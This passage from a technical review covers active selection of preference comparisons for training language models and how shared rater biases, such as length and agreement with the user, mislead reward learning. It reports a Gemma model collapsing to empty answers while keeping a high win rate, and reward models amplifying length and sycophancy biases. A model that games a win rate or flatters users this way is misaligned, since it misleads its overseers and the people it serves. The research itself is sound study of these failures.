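Dwaracherla and colleagues also found that a good ensemble is not enough without a good selection rule. They kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed throughout and sampled 100 responses to each prompt. After training, the reward model picked the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and the win rate measured how often the simulated rater preferred that pick to an ordinary response. They compared four ways to choose a pair:

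- **Passive:** two responses at random.
- **Boltzmann:** two responses at random, with higher odds for those that a single reward model scores highly.
- **Infomax:** the pair with the highest variance across the ensemble, which is the rule that Asghari and colleagues later used.
- **Double Thompson sampling:** the favourite response of one randomly drawn ensemble member against the favourite of another.

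Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that passive choice reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept using labels on poor responses.

Surprisingly, then, the 2026 system uses the variance rule. Asghari and colleagues do not compare it with double Thompson sampling. One possible reason for its success is that their language model changes. A fixed model keeps producing the same kinds of poor response, so infomax can keep wasting labels on them, whereas an improving model produces fewer. The final tests also differ. Picking the best of 100 responses depends heavily on how well the reward model ranks the top few, and double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels on those.

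Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reached a different conclusion. They generated responses with 30 open-weight models of varying quality, chose one pair per prompt, and used a large language model as the rater. They used each set of labels to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with eight billion parameters by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each labelled pair, DPO makes the language model more likely to produce the winner and less likely to produce the loser than it was before fine-tuning.

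Their two new rules are meant to pair responses that differ greatly in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws two ensemble members and pairs the response that one scores highest with the response that the other scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could most plausibly win by a wide margin. The table shows improvements over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

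| Choice of pair | Fine-tuned model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large against small Qwen model, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Differences below 0.008 in the first column or 0.02 in the second could be due to chance. For fine-tuning, InfoMax and double Thompson sampling were both worse than random choice. For the reward model, InfoMax was level with random choice and double Thompson sampling was clearly worse. (This InfoMax uses the width of a confidence interval instead of a variance, but the idea is the same.)

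The last row helps to explain the first column. Its method always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It uses no labels, yet it gave the best average for the fine-tuned model. The contrast between the two texts evidently matters more for DPO than any information in the label. If the learner is already 95% sure which response will win, the label can provide at most 0.29 bits of information, but the pair may still be an excellent training example.

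This partly reconciles the results. In DPO, each labelled pair is both a source of information and a training example. The DeepMind system separates these roles. It uses the labels to train a reward model, then uses the model's scores to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, which gives large gaps without a rater. A variance rule can therefore be a poor choice for DPO but a good one for a system with a reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model without a reward model, and those versions did only somewhat better than the offline baseline.

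The savings in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also differ between fine-tuning and reward modeling. With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 labels for random pairs. This is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. Reward models needed about 40,000 labels to match training on the complete dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third. The smaller saving is the better guide to how much selection increases the information labels provide about preferences.

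The results also depend on the training method. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related methods, IPO and SimPO, their two rules remained among the best. Random choice and double Thompson sampling did much better than under DPO, but only with large datasets. The Qwen pairing did much worse than under DPO.

### Random choice as a competitor

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active and random selection in online DPO, where each new pair comes from the current model. They used four language models with up to seven billion parameters, with several reward models and GPT-5 models as raters. Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random selection. With the GPT-5 family as raters, random selection had the higher average win rate in all six settings, by 3 to 19 percentage points.

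Their active rule, however, is very different from a variance rule and uses no ensemble. It first picks the prompts on which the language model's output varies most. Among these, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, a score that DPO derives from how much training has changed the probability of each response. But output may vary only because an answer can be phrased in many ways, and a large difference in implicit reward means that the model already rates one response well above the other. The rule does not look for uncertainty that a label could remove, so its failure is weak evidence about rules that do.

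The experiment shows that random selection can be a strong baseline. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses sampled from the current model are already varied and relevant enough to learn from, and that pretraining leaves only a small adjustment to make.

Each cycle of querying and updating also took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 with random choice. Whether this 20-fold increase matters depends on the price of a label. If a suitable processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents. That is far more than the cost of a judgement by an AI model, but less than a fifth of the cost of a human label at Lambert's prices, even if each cycle yields only one label. If a rater is waiting for the next query, the delay could be a bigger problem than the cost.

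Oh and colleagues also show that a win rate can be misleading. In one run with a safety-focused reward model as the rater, a small Gemma model gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all sixteen of its sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%. They therefore also measured performance on standard benchmarks. Active selection sometimes prevented such collapses, but with another model and dataset it led to one that didn't occur with random choice. Asghari and colleagues print some sensible answers from their trained model, including a correct solution to a maths problem that the offline model got wrong. However, their main results are win rates under the simulator that supplied the labels.

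A more recent experiment, in *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), has a better control for selection. It uses an ensemble to decide which prompts the rater should label. Each member of the ensemble votes for the best of 20 responses. The prompt goes to the rater if the votes are widely spread, and the ensemble labels it if they mostly agree. The language model trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the rater's, so it can't reinforce its own mistakes.

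For prompts that go to the rater, AERO chooses the first response by Thompson sampling and the second by variance. The table gives final win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of labels in brackets. In this benchmark, an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model, and the win rate is corrected for length. Online DPO uses random pairs, and SEA is an earlier method that also uses an ensemble.

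| Language model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used about half as many labels as online DPO and scored higher each time, although the result for the largest model comes from a single run. For the smallest model, Singhal and colleagues also tested a version that sent the same share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random. AERO had a higher average win rate over three runs at every label budget. Choosing which prompts to label therefore helped, beyond the benefit of collecting fewer labels and filling in the rest.

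Differences in baseline help explain why these experiments disagree. A tenfold saving over an offline system and a twofold saving over an online one could come from equally good selection rules. Model size does not explain the disagreement, since AERO did well with models of one and eight billion parameters, while InfoMax did worse than random choice when Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model. Much larger models may behave differently. Oh and colleagues suspect that stronger pretraining would leave even less for selection to improve, but they did not test this.

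### Labels from people

All of these experiments except Gleave and Irving's used simulated raters or AI judges. Results with human labels are less encouraging, though there are few of them here and they come from different kinds of task. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) covers simulated control tasks, in which a program learns a reward from comparisons between sequences of movements. Its active method matched or outperformed other algorithms on most of twelve tasks when the labels were computer-generated. When crowd workers supplied the labels, no method did better by choosing comparisons actively than by choosing them at random, and none predicted the workers' choices well.

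Zhao and Jun did report that their rule, which looks for near-ties that are still uncertain, outperformed random choice on real-world preference data. So the null results do not show that selection always fails with human labels. They may be due to poor uncertainty estimates, or to differences between raters that a single score per response cannot represent.

Human error may also depend on which queries the algorithm selects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that queries chosen only for how informative they are can be hard for people to answer. In the DeepMind simulator, a rater's accuracy depends only on the difference between two scores. A person may also struggle when both responses are long or when they differ on a technical point.

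Suppose a rater picks the better response 73% of the time in ordinary pairs but only 62% of the time in pairs the algorithm selects. If the learner starts with even odds, a label for an ordinary pair provides 0.16 bits about which response is better, and a label for a selected pair provides 0.04. The algorithm would need almost four times as many labels to learn the same amount about each pair, which would cancel most of the savings in these experiments.

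AERO includes a filter that might help by discarding pairs for which the ensemble's members, on average, predict something close to a coin flip (roughly between 29% and 71%). Removing the filter made only a small difference, but the simulated rater in that experiment always picked the response with the higher score. There were no random errors to avoid, so the filter had little opportunity to help.

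## What happens when raters share a bias?

A learner can choose its queries by a sound rule and compute its posterior correctly, yet still become confident that the wrong response is best if it makes false assumptions about why raters choose as they do.

### A longer response that keeps winning

In the earlier padding example, the concise response A is better than the longer response B by 1 in log odds, but the raters' shared bias favors B by 2, so A wins only 27% of the time.

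The learner is told that the scores differ by 1, starts with even odds on which response is better, and does not account for length. Each label moves its log odds by 1 towards the response the rater picked. B wins 73% of the labels and A wins 27%, so the log odds move towards B by an average of 0.46 per label. After ten labels, they favour B by 4.6 on average, which gives typical odds of about 100 to 1. After 25 labels, the typical odds are about 100,000 to 1.

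When the learner's odds reach 100 to 1 against the truth, its entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.08 bits, an information gain of 0.92 bits. The labels were well worth buying by this measure, but the probability the learner gives to the truth has fallen from 50% to 1%.

The learner can't detect the problem from the labels. If B really were better by 1 and raters had no bias, B would also win 73% of the time. The two cases produce the same pattern of labels, so the learner's model fits the data perfectly.

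When IDS wrongly puts the odds that B is better at 100 to 1, it estimates that showing B twice has an expected regret of 0.02. It therefore shows B twice in 98% of rounds and compares A with B in the other 2%. The true regret of showing B twice is 2.

A shared bias reverses the result only if it is larger than the true difference between the responses, so even a slight bias can reverse a close comparison. If A were better by 3, it would still win 73% of the time, and the learner would correctly pick A but underestimate its advantage.

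### How strongly real raters lean

A lean of 2 is large, and recent measurements suggest smaller ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked practising attorneys to compare legal documents that a language model had written at different levels of quality. The better document was almost always longer. The researchers then had the model rewrite the worse document to be longer than the better one, and twelve of the attorneys judged 300 of these altered pairs. These attorneys had picked the better document in 70% of the original pairs, but picked it in only 44% of the altered ones.

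In log odds, those rates are 0.86 and −0.25. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about 0.56 and everything else for 0.30. The lean is much smaller than 2, but it is still nearly twice the remaining difference in quality. The estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 11 to 41 percentage points. Yang and colleagues caution that a longer document may contain more useful analysis, in which case preferring it is not a bias.

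In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. They used a language model to add one feature to a response, such as padding or jargon, while keeping the rest of the content the same. People's choices correlated slightly negatively with the added features (−0.12 on average across five features), which suggests that people often like longer answers because of what the extra text says. Reward models trained on a widely used preference dataset correlated positively with the same features (+0.36). A learner can therefore acquire a bias that its raters mostly lack, because features like length tend to accompany quality in the training data. According to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), RLHF can greatly amplify a slight skew towards length.

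*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers. An AI model judged which answer in each pair had more of a given trait. The more verbose answer won more often than it lost, with a margin equal to 16% of all pairs. The margin was 10% for the more confident answer and 11% for the more factually correct one, while answers that admitted more uncertainty lost by 5%. In a second dataset, the margin for verbosity was 30% to 32% among experts and 37% among non-experts, so hiring experts may weaken the preference for verbosity but doesn't remove it. The effect was smaller in the data from *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones.

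Raters may also share a bias toward responses that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how far each response agreed with the user's claims. The table leaves out pairs in which both responses agreed equally.

| Dataset | Raters chose the more agreeable response | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 59% | 0.35 |
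| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 52% | 0.10 |

Much of this preference is harmless, because it was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a valid factual claim. It is more worrying when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In those cases, the more agreeable response won by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, but lost by 2 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

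The bias therefore depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Chatbot Arena's users judge answers to their own questions, and HH-RLHF's raters were told to choose as if they had written the requests. However, the three datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test the conjecture.

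Part of any bias also varies from rater to rater. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyses ratings from 1,396 people and finds stable differences in how much weight they give to length. If half the raters favour longer text by 2 and the rest don't favour it at all, A wins 27% of the time in one group and 73% in the other. Overall, A wins half the time, so the pair looks like a tie.

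### Biases that cancel

Some biases are unrelated to the responses themselves. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the second response they saw by about 5 percentage points, possibly because it was fresher in their minds, though stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. This bias is roughly 0.1 in log odds. If response A is better by 1 in log odds, it wins 75.0% of the time when it comes second and 71.1% when it comes first. When the order is random, A wins 73.06% of the time on average, almost the same as the 73.11% expected without the bias.

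Even an order lean of 2 would leave A winning 61% of the time, so the learner would underestimate A's advantage but still correctly identify A as better. Order effects also seem small in practice. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the order reversed, and human raters were more than 90% consistent.

Kirschner and Krause prove a more general result for numerical ratings, where the learner picks an option and sees its true score plus random noise and an offset. The offset might come from a strict rater, a badly calibrated instrument or an adversary. It can be present in every round and can change in response to earlier events. The only restriction is that it cannot depend on which option the learner picks in the current round.

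The learner can remove the offset caused by a shared bias in two ways. It can get ratings for two options in random order and subtract one from the other. Or it can toss a coin to choose which of the two to have rated, double the rating, and reverse its sign if the coin picked the second option.

Suppose response A deserves a 6 and response B a 5, but the rater adds 3 to every score. If the rater scores both, the learner calculates 9 − 8 = 1, the true difference. If the rater instead adds 3 to the first score and 4 to the second, the result is 0 when A goes first and 2 when B does, which still averages 1. If the rater scores only one response, the learner records 2 × 9 = 18 when the coin picks A and −2 × 8 = −16 when it picks B, which also averages 1.

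Both methods turn ratings into unbiased comparisons, so the learner can use the earlier pairwise version of IDS. The regret bound has the same form, but is multiplied by the size of the noise plus a limit on the offset. For the single-rating method, the limit applies to the offset itself. In the example, each result is 17 away from the true difference, and it would take over 1,000 ratings to distinguish a difference of 1 from zero with reasonable confidence. For the two-rating method, the limit applies only to the change in the offset between the two ratings, so the offset itself can drift without limit. The learner must be given the relevant limit in advance.

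Kirschner and Krause tested these methods on linear problems with 20 options and four features, averaging the results over 50 runs. They compared the methods with a standard upper-confidence rule that ignores offsets.

| Offset | Upper-confidence rule | IDS, one rating | IDS, two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best | Close behind | Close behind |
| Minus the previous observation | Much worse | Good | Best |
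| Steady downward drift | Regret grows linearly | Regret grows linearly | Good |
| Drift plus the previous observation | Much worse | Good | Varied |

Ignoring the offset was sometimes less harmful. In a nonlinear problem with an offset that imitated an instrument recalibrating itself, the upper-confidence rule did as well as the two-rating method and better than the single-rating method. When the offset drifted without limit, only the two-rating method kept working.

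Ordinary preference labels already partly protect against biases that affect both responses equally. One rater sees both responses at about the same time, so a strict or generous mood shifts both scores by the same amount. But length bias favors the longer response wherever it appears. If the rater adds 2 to B for its length, B's score rises from 5 to 7 while A's stays at 6, and both of Kirschner and Krause's methods give an average difference of −1 instead of 1. They accurately measure the difference in quality plus the difference in bias, rather than the difference in quality alone.

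### Close comparisons and hidden differences

Length bias adds something irrelevant to a rater's judgement. Raters can also miss something relevant. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, combines both effects in one formula:

log odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is how much better A is than B, as judged by a rater who has considered everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is how much of that difference influences the actual choice. The default η covers biases unrelated to the difference, such as a preference for longer responses or for a particular position. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that β is 1 and η is 0 for every pair. In the length example, Δ is 1, β is 1 and η is −2.

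The formula separates two reasons a comparison may be hard: the answers are close in quality, or raters miss the difference between them. Suppose two medical answers are equally fluent, but B recommends ten times the safe dose, so Δ is 4. If raters rarely check doses, β might be 0.05. The log odds are then 0.2, and A wins 55% of the time. Careful raters comparing two sound answers with a true difference of 0.2 would also prefer the better one 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model treats both pairs as near-ties.

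People do overlook differences like this. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, even with indicators of the chatbot's confidence on display. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that crowd workers trusted assertive answers more and were less likely to notice factual errors in them.

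#### A random label that reveals almost nothing

If β and η are both zero, the rater's choice is a coin toss. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, but provides no information about which response is better. When β is small but positive and there is no default, Xing shows that a label provides approximately β² × Var(Δ) / 8 nats of information, where Var(Δ) is the variance of the possible differences. Halving attention therefore cuts the information to a quarter.

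Suppose response A is equally likely to be better or worse than response B by 1. A label provides 0.16 bits if raters pay full attention (β = 1), but only 0.0018 bits, about ninety times less, if β is 0.1. A learner that assumes full attention still calculates 0.16 bits for every label, so IDS would rank this query as highly as one that raters can answer.

Such a learner also becomes overconfident. With a β of 0.1, the better response wins 52.5% of the time, so the labels are close to random. But the learner still moves its log odds by 1 after each label. After 25 labels, it has odds of at least 20 to 1 in favour of one response about 70% of the time, and it favours the wrong response about 40% of the time. A learner that also estimates the size of the difference would tend to rate the two responses as nearly equal.

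#### How many labels a hidden difference needs

Let δ be the size of the true difference between two responses, and suppose the learner only has to find out which is better. Xing proves that the number of labels must grow at least as fast as 1/(β²δ²). To keep the chance of error to 5%, the learner needs at least

3.24 / (β²δ²)

labels, even if it knows β. When δ is 1, this minimum is about 3 with full attention and 324 with a β of 0.1. At Lambert's prices, 324 labels for one pair would cost between $324 and $3,240. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough.

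A related limit applies when the learner must choose among many possible sets of scores, even if it uses earlier answers to pick each query. Choosing better pairs can therefore help only by finding comparisons in which raters notice more of what matters, and it can't make up for inattention that affects every available pair.

### What choices cannot reveal

A natural response is to have the learner estimate β and η along with the scores. Xing proves that raters' choices alone are not enough. If A wins 27% of the time, the log odds are −1, and all of these explanations fit perfectly:

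| How much better A is | Attention (β) | Default (η) | Log odds of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −2 | −1 |

In general, for any set of scores and any attention levels, some defaults exactly reproduce the observed choices. If there are no defaults but attention can vary between pairs, the choices show which response in each pair is better but not by how much, because any scores that order each pair as the majority does will fit.

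More labels give a better estimate of the total log odds, but they don't help divide it between the three causes, and neither does a larger reward model. If a Bayesian learner allows for all three causes, how it divides the total will depend on its prior, however much data it collects. Allowing for all three is still safer than ruling out bias from the start, as the learner in the length example did.

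### Right majorities, wrong ranking

If attention varies between pairs, a reward model can rank responses incorrectly even when most raters judge each pair correctly. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily notice B's advantage over C, but pay less attention to the differences between A and the other two. The table uses one version of the example, with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels for each pair.

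| Comparison | Raters who choose the better response | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first. When every pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins. With 100 labels per pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 times and B wins 40 + 88 = 128 times. B loses to A in most of their comparisons, but it has more total wins because it beats C more often than A does. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would reduce the learner's uncertainty about this ranking.

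The fit goes wrong because no single set of scores can reproduce all three results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds for A over B and B over C should add up to the log odds for A over C. Here the first two are 0.4 and 2.0, for a total of 2.4, but the observed log odds for A over C are 0.4.

Xing looked for similar inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena votes, treating each language model as an item with one score. Leaving out ties and pairs of models with few votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds was inconsistent with any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where random noise was the only source of inconsistency. Fewer than 1% of the simulations produced an inconsistency as large as the one in the actual votes.

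The inconsistency is probably real, but it is small. After a correction for noise, using a single score per model loses about 0.0013 bits per vote. The result is also weaker when ties count as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that limited attention may not be the cause, since combining votes from different people and prompts can produce the same pattern.

The evidence that raters vary in attention or skill is better, though it comes from a visual task. In data that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some people's log odds of choosing one bar over the other six times as much as it affected others'.

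A consistent length bias would not show up in the Chatbot Arena test. If raters favor a long response by the same amount in every comparison, the log odds still add up correctly. The Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly, with scores equal to quality plus bias. A small inconsistency therefore doesn't mean the bias is small.

### How the selection rule changes the error

When the model of the rater is correct, the choice of pairs affects how quickly the learner finds the true scores. When the model is wrong, it can also change which scores the learner ends up with. Xing shows that the fitted scores are a compromise between inconsistent comparisons, and the pairs with the most labels have the most influence. In the three-response example, we can keep the raters the same and change only how the labels are divided:

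| Labels for A–B, A–C and B–C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.68 | 1.49 | 0 |
| One third each | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0 |

Of the three learners, only the one that uses half its labels on the two leading responses gets the right ranking. This seems to favour rules designed to gain information about the best response, since they also concentrate on the leading responses.

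But the opposite can happen just as easily. Suppose A is still the best response, but a bias makes 60% of raters choose B over A. A beats C 88% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. This is the same example with A and B swapped. Equal sampling now ranks A first, because A's strong record against C makes up for its losses to B. Using half the labels to compare A with B puts B first instead, because concentrating on the leading contenders gives more weight to the one comparison that most raters get wrong.

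If raters share a bias that is consistent across pairs, the learner fits the same scores whichever pairs it samples, provided that it has enough labels and the comparisons link all the responses. The choice of pairs then neither causes the error nor corrects it. When the bias varies from pair to pair, however, the kind of pair the selection rule prefers can greatly affect the scores.

A rule that favors near-ties, such as Zhao and Jun's, collects more labels on pairs whose true difference may be smaller than the raters' shared bias. It may also collect more labels on pairs whose differences raters miss, because these look like near-ties to a learner that assumes raters pay full attention. A variance rule tends to pair dissimilar responses early in training, and these probably differ more in length and format than a random pair would. If so, its labels would reflect the raters' shared biases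 more than randomly chosen labels do, even though the learner calculates a larger information gain for each one.

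## Can the choice of comparisons allow for biased raters?

Researchers have proposed several ways to account for possible shared bias among raters when choosing queries, but each depends on knowledge that ordinary labels do not provide.

### Counting only information about quality

One approach is to include the bias in the posterior and count only the information that a label gives about true quality. Suppose two responses have scores that differ by 1, we don't know which is better, and there is a 20% chance that something misleads the raters and reverses their preference. A rater picks the better response 73% of the time normally and 27% of the time when misled, which averages to 64%. One label then provides 0.056 bits about which response is better, compared with 0.160 bits if raters were never misled.

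The value of further labels depends on whether raters are misled separately or together.

| Labels for the pair | Raters never misled | Each rater misled independently | All raters misled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.160 bits | 0.056 bits | 0.056 bits |
| Two | 0.287 bits | 0.108 bits | 0.095 bits |
| Unlimited | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.278 bits |

If each rater is misled independently, the errors average out. Labels can still resolve the full bit of uncertainty about which response is better, although reaching 95% confidence takes about 20 labels on average instead of six. If all the raters are misled together, even unlimited labels reveal only which response they favour. That response is better 80% of the time, so 0.722 bits of uncertainty remain. Two labels from raters who are never misled provide more information than any number from this group.

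*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers errors that raters share because of their working conditions, and gives the example of a preference that shifts from 50% to 53%. With 1,000 labels, that shift would give the wrongly preferred response a majority about 97% of the time.

Allowing for bias stops the learner from wasting labels in this example, but it does not help the learner pick the right response, since its best guess is still the one that raters favour. As the information from further labels approaches zero, IDS almost always shows the favoured response twice, which uses no label. Allowing for bias also makes the learner easier to correct. After 25 labels in the earlier length example, a learner that ignored bias would typically switch to the other response only if trusted labels favoured it by 12. A learner that allows a 20% chance of shared error never goes beyond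 odds of 4 to 1, so a lead of two trusted labels is enough.

### Spending labels on the bias itself

The developer can also test the raters on a second pair whose correct order is already known. Suppose that whatever misleads them on the first pair would also mislead them on the second. At the start, a label for the second pair provides no information about the first. But once many raters have favoured one response in the first pair, learning whether they are misled reveals whether that response is better. A label for the second pair then provides 0.104 bits about the first, while another label for the first pair provides almost none. IDS, which looks only one step ahead, would start with the first pair and switch to the second later.

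Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023) study this choice in general in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*. A nuisance parameter is an unknown, such as the raters' bias, that affects the data but is not of interest. A learner with a limited budget has to divide it between estimating the quantity of interest and estimating the nuisance parameter.

Neglecting the nuisance can leave the learner worse off than if it had collected no data. Sloman and colleagues call this negative interference, which occurs when the learner's prior for the nuisance is wrong. If the raters in our example really are misled, the first label moves the learner away from the truth by 0.25 bits on average, although its model predicted a gain of 0.056 bits. Sloman and colleagues prove that in extreme cases no finite amount of data is enough to learn the truth. Milder interference was common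 in their simulations.

### Choosing pairs that separate quality from bias

Sometimes the developer has many biased labels and a few trusted ones. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this case in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, with language models as the biased raters and people as the trusted ones. They assume that the log odds of a person's choice depend on the difference in reward, and that the log odds of an AI judge's choice equal the same difference plus a bias term that depends on measurable features of the pair.

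Suppose the reward depends only on the number of correct facts, and the bias only on length. Let x be the difference between two responses in correct facts and w the difference in length. After allowing for the unknown size of the bias, the information about how much people value facts is

A − C² / D

where A, C and D are the sums over all labels of p(1 − p)x², p(1 − p)xw and p(1 − p)w², and p is the probability that the judge picks the first response. The subtracted part is the information lost because facts and length vary together.

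Suppose there are 100 labels, all for nearly even pairs, so that p(1 − p) is about 0.25. In each pair, one response has one more correct fact, and the responses differ in length by one unit.

| Pairs in which the more factual response is longer | Apparent information | Information after allowing for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |

A rule that ignores bias does not distinguish between these three sets of labels. But the first set is useless, because the judge's preference for the more factual response could come entirely from a preference for length. The rule that Du and colleagues propose therefore selects for pairs in which the bias favours the lower-quality response. It also gives more weight to the errors in reward that would most affect the final policy, and it has no term for regret during labelling.

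In tests on Chatbot Arena data with 17 AI judges and 15 budgets, the rule produced policies with 29.1% lower average regret, measured with a proxy, than a matched rule that ignored the bias when choosing pairs. Both rules corrected for bias when fitting the reward, so the improvement came from the choice of pairs. The improvement tended to be larger when quality and bias were harder to separate.

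Du and colleagues point out that actively selecting pairs can undo a one-time correction of the judge based on trusted labels. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long answers to medical ones by the same amount. The two errors cancel in a balanced sample, but not if the selection rule then picks mostly coding questions.

The method needs trusted labels and a good description of the bias. Xing proved that raters' choices alone cannot separate quality from unrestricted bias, so the developer has to restrict the form the bias can take. Du and colleagues learn the relevant features from earlier human and AI labels, and show that errors in those features can make their rule worse than the simpler one. If the features describe length and format but raters are swayed by a confident tone, the learner will still count confidence as quality.

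### Choosing the rater as well as the pair

Raters also differ in skill, so a developer could choose who answers each query. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) chooses the pair of responses and the rater together. For each topic, it gives each rater a "rationality" β, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. A lawyer might have a β of 2 for legal questions and 0.5 for music.

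If z is the difference between two responses' features, a label adds

p(1 − p) × β² × zzᵀ

to the learner's information matrix, where p is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. At each step, the algorithm picks the pair and rater that most increase the determinant of this matrix. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible reward parameters, a criterion known as D-optimality.

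A less rational rater can be more informative than a more rational one. Suppose two scores differ by 1. A rater with a β of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and p(1 − p)β² is 0.42. A rater with a β of 5 picks it 99% of the time, and p(1 − p)β² is only 0.17. The second rater almost always gives the same answer, so its labels give little information about the size of the difference. Less accurate raters lose this advantage if the goal is only to learn which response is better. D-optimality measures information about the whole reward function, so it may also use labels on responses that have no chance of being best.

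Liu and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers, with a budget of 5,000 labels. They sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. The fitted reward models then chose among two to four answers to each question. The table shows the average human score of the chosen answers.

| What the algorithm selects | Batches of 50 labels | Batches of 100 labels |
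|---|---|---|
| Pair and rater | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Rater only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pair only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both gave the best results, and Liu and colleagues report a statistically significant lead over every alternative. But the improvement over random choice was small, at 1.0 and 0.5 points, and choosing only the pair did worse than random choice. These results are more relevant than most of the simulations because they use human ratings, but the budget appears to leave out the labels needed to estimate each group's rationality.

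*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds a price for asking each rater and the option of not asking at all. For each question, a rater compares two items. The learner simulates many possible sequences of future actions and answers, whereas IDS looks one step ahead. Jeon and Van Roy based their problem of costly questions on this work.

In one test, a program recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. One professor answered at random, one did only slightly better, and one was almost always right. Over 1,000 rounds, the program earned more reward when it chose which professor to ask than when it was assigned one at random. With random assignment, it typically failed to find the best conference. The problem was small enough to track the program's beliefs almost exactly, which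 is not possible for a language model.

Neither method can represent misled raters, because both require β to be zero or more, and a reversed preference would need a negative value. Both also assume that all raters share the same underlying scores, so if every rater prefers padded responses, the one who favours padding most consistently counts as the most "rational".

Estimating rationality raises the same problem. Freedman and colleagues estimate it from how often a rater picks the better of two items, so someone has to know which item is better. Without known answers, a developer may have to use agreement with other raters. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a model that estimates each rater's quality and gives less weight to poor raters. Across 62 unscreened raters, the quality scores had a 0.72 correlation with agreement with the final ranking.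 This weighting works well against careless raters. In the length example, though, a rater with no length bias would agree with the majority only 27% of the time and would look worse than someone choosing at random.

### Buying better judgements

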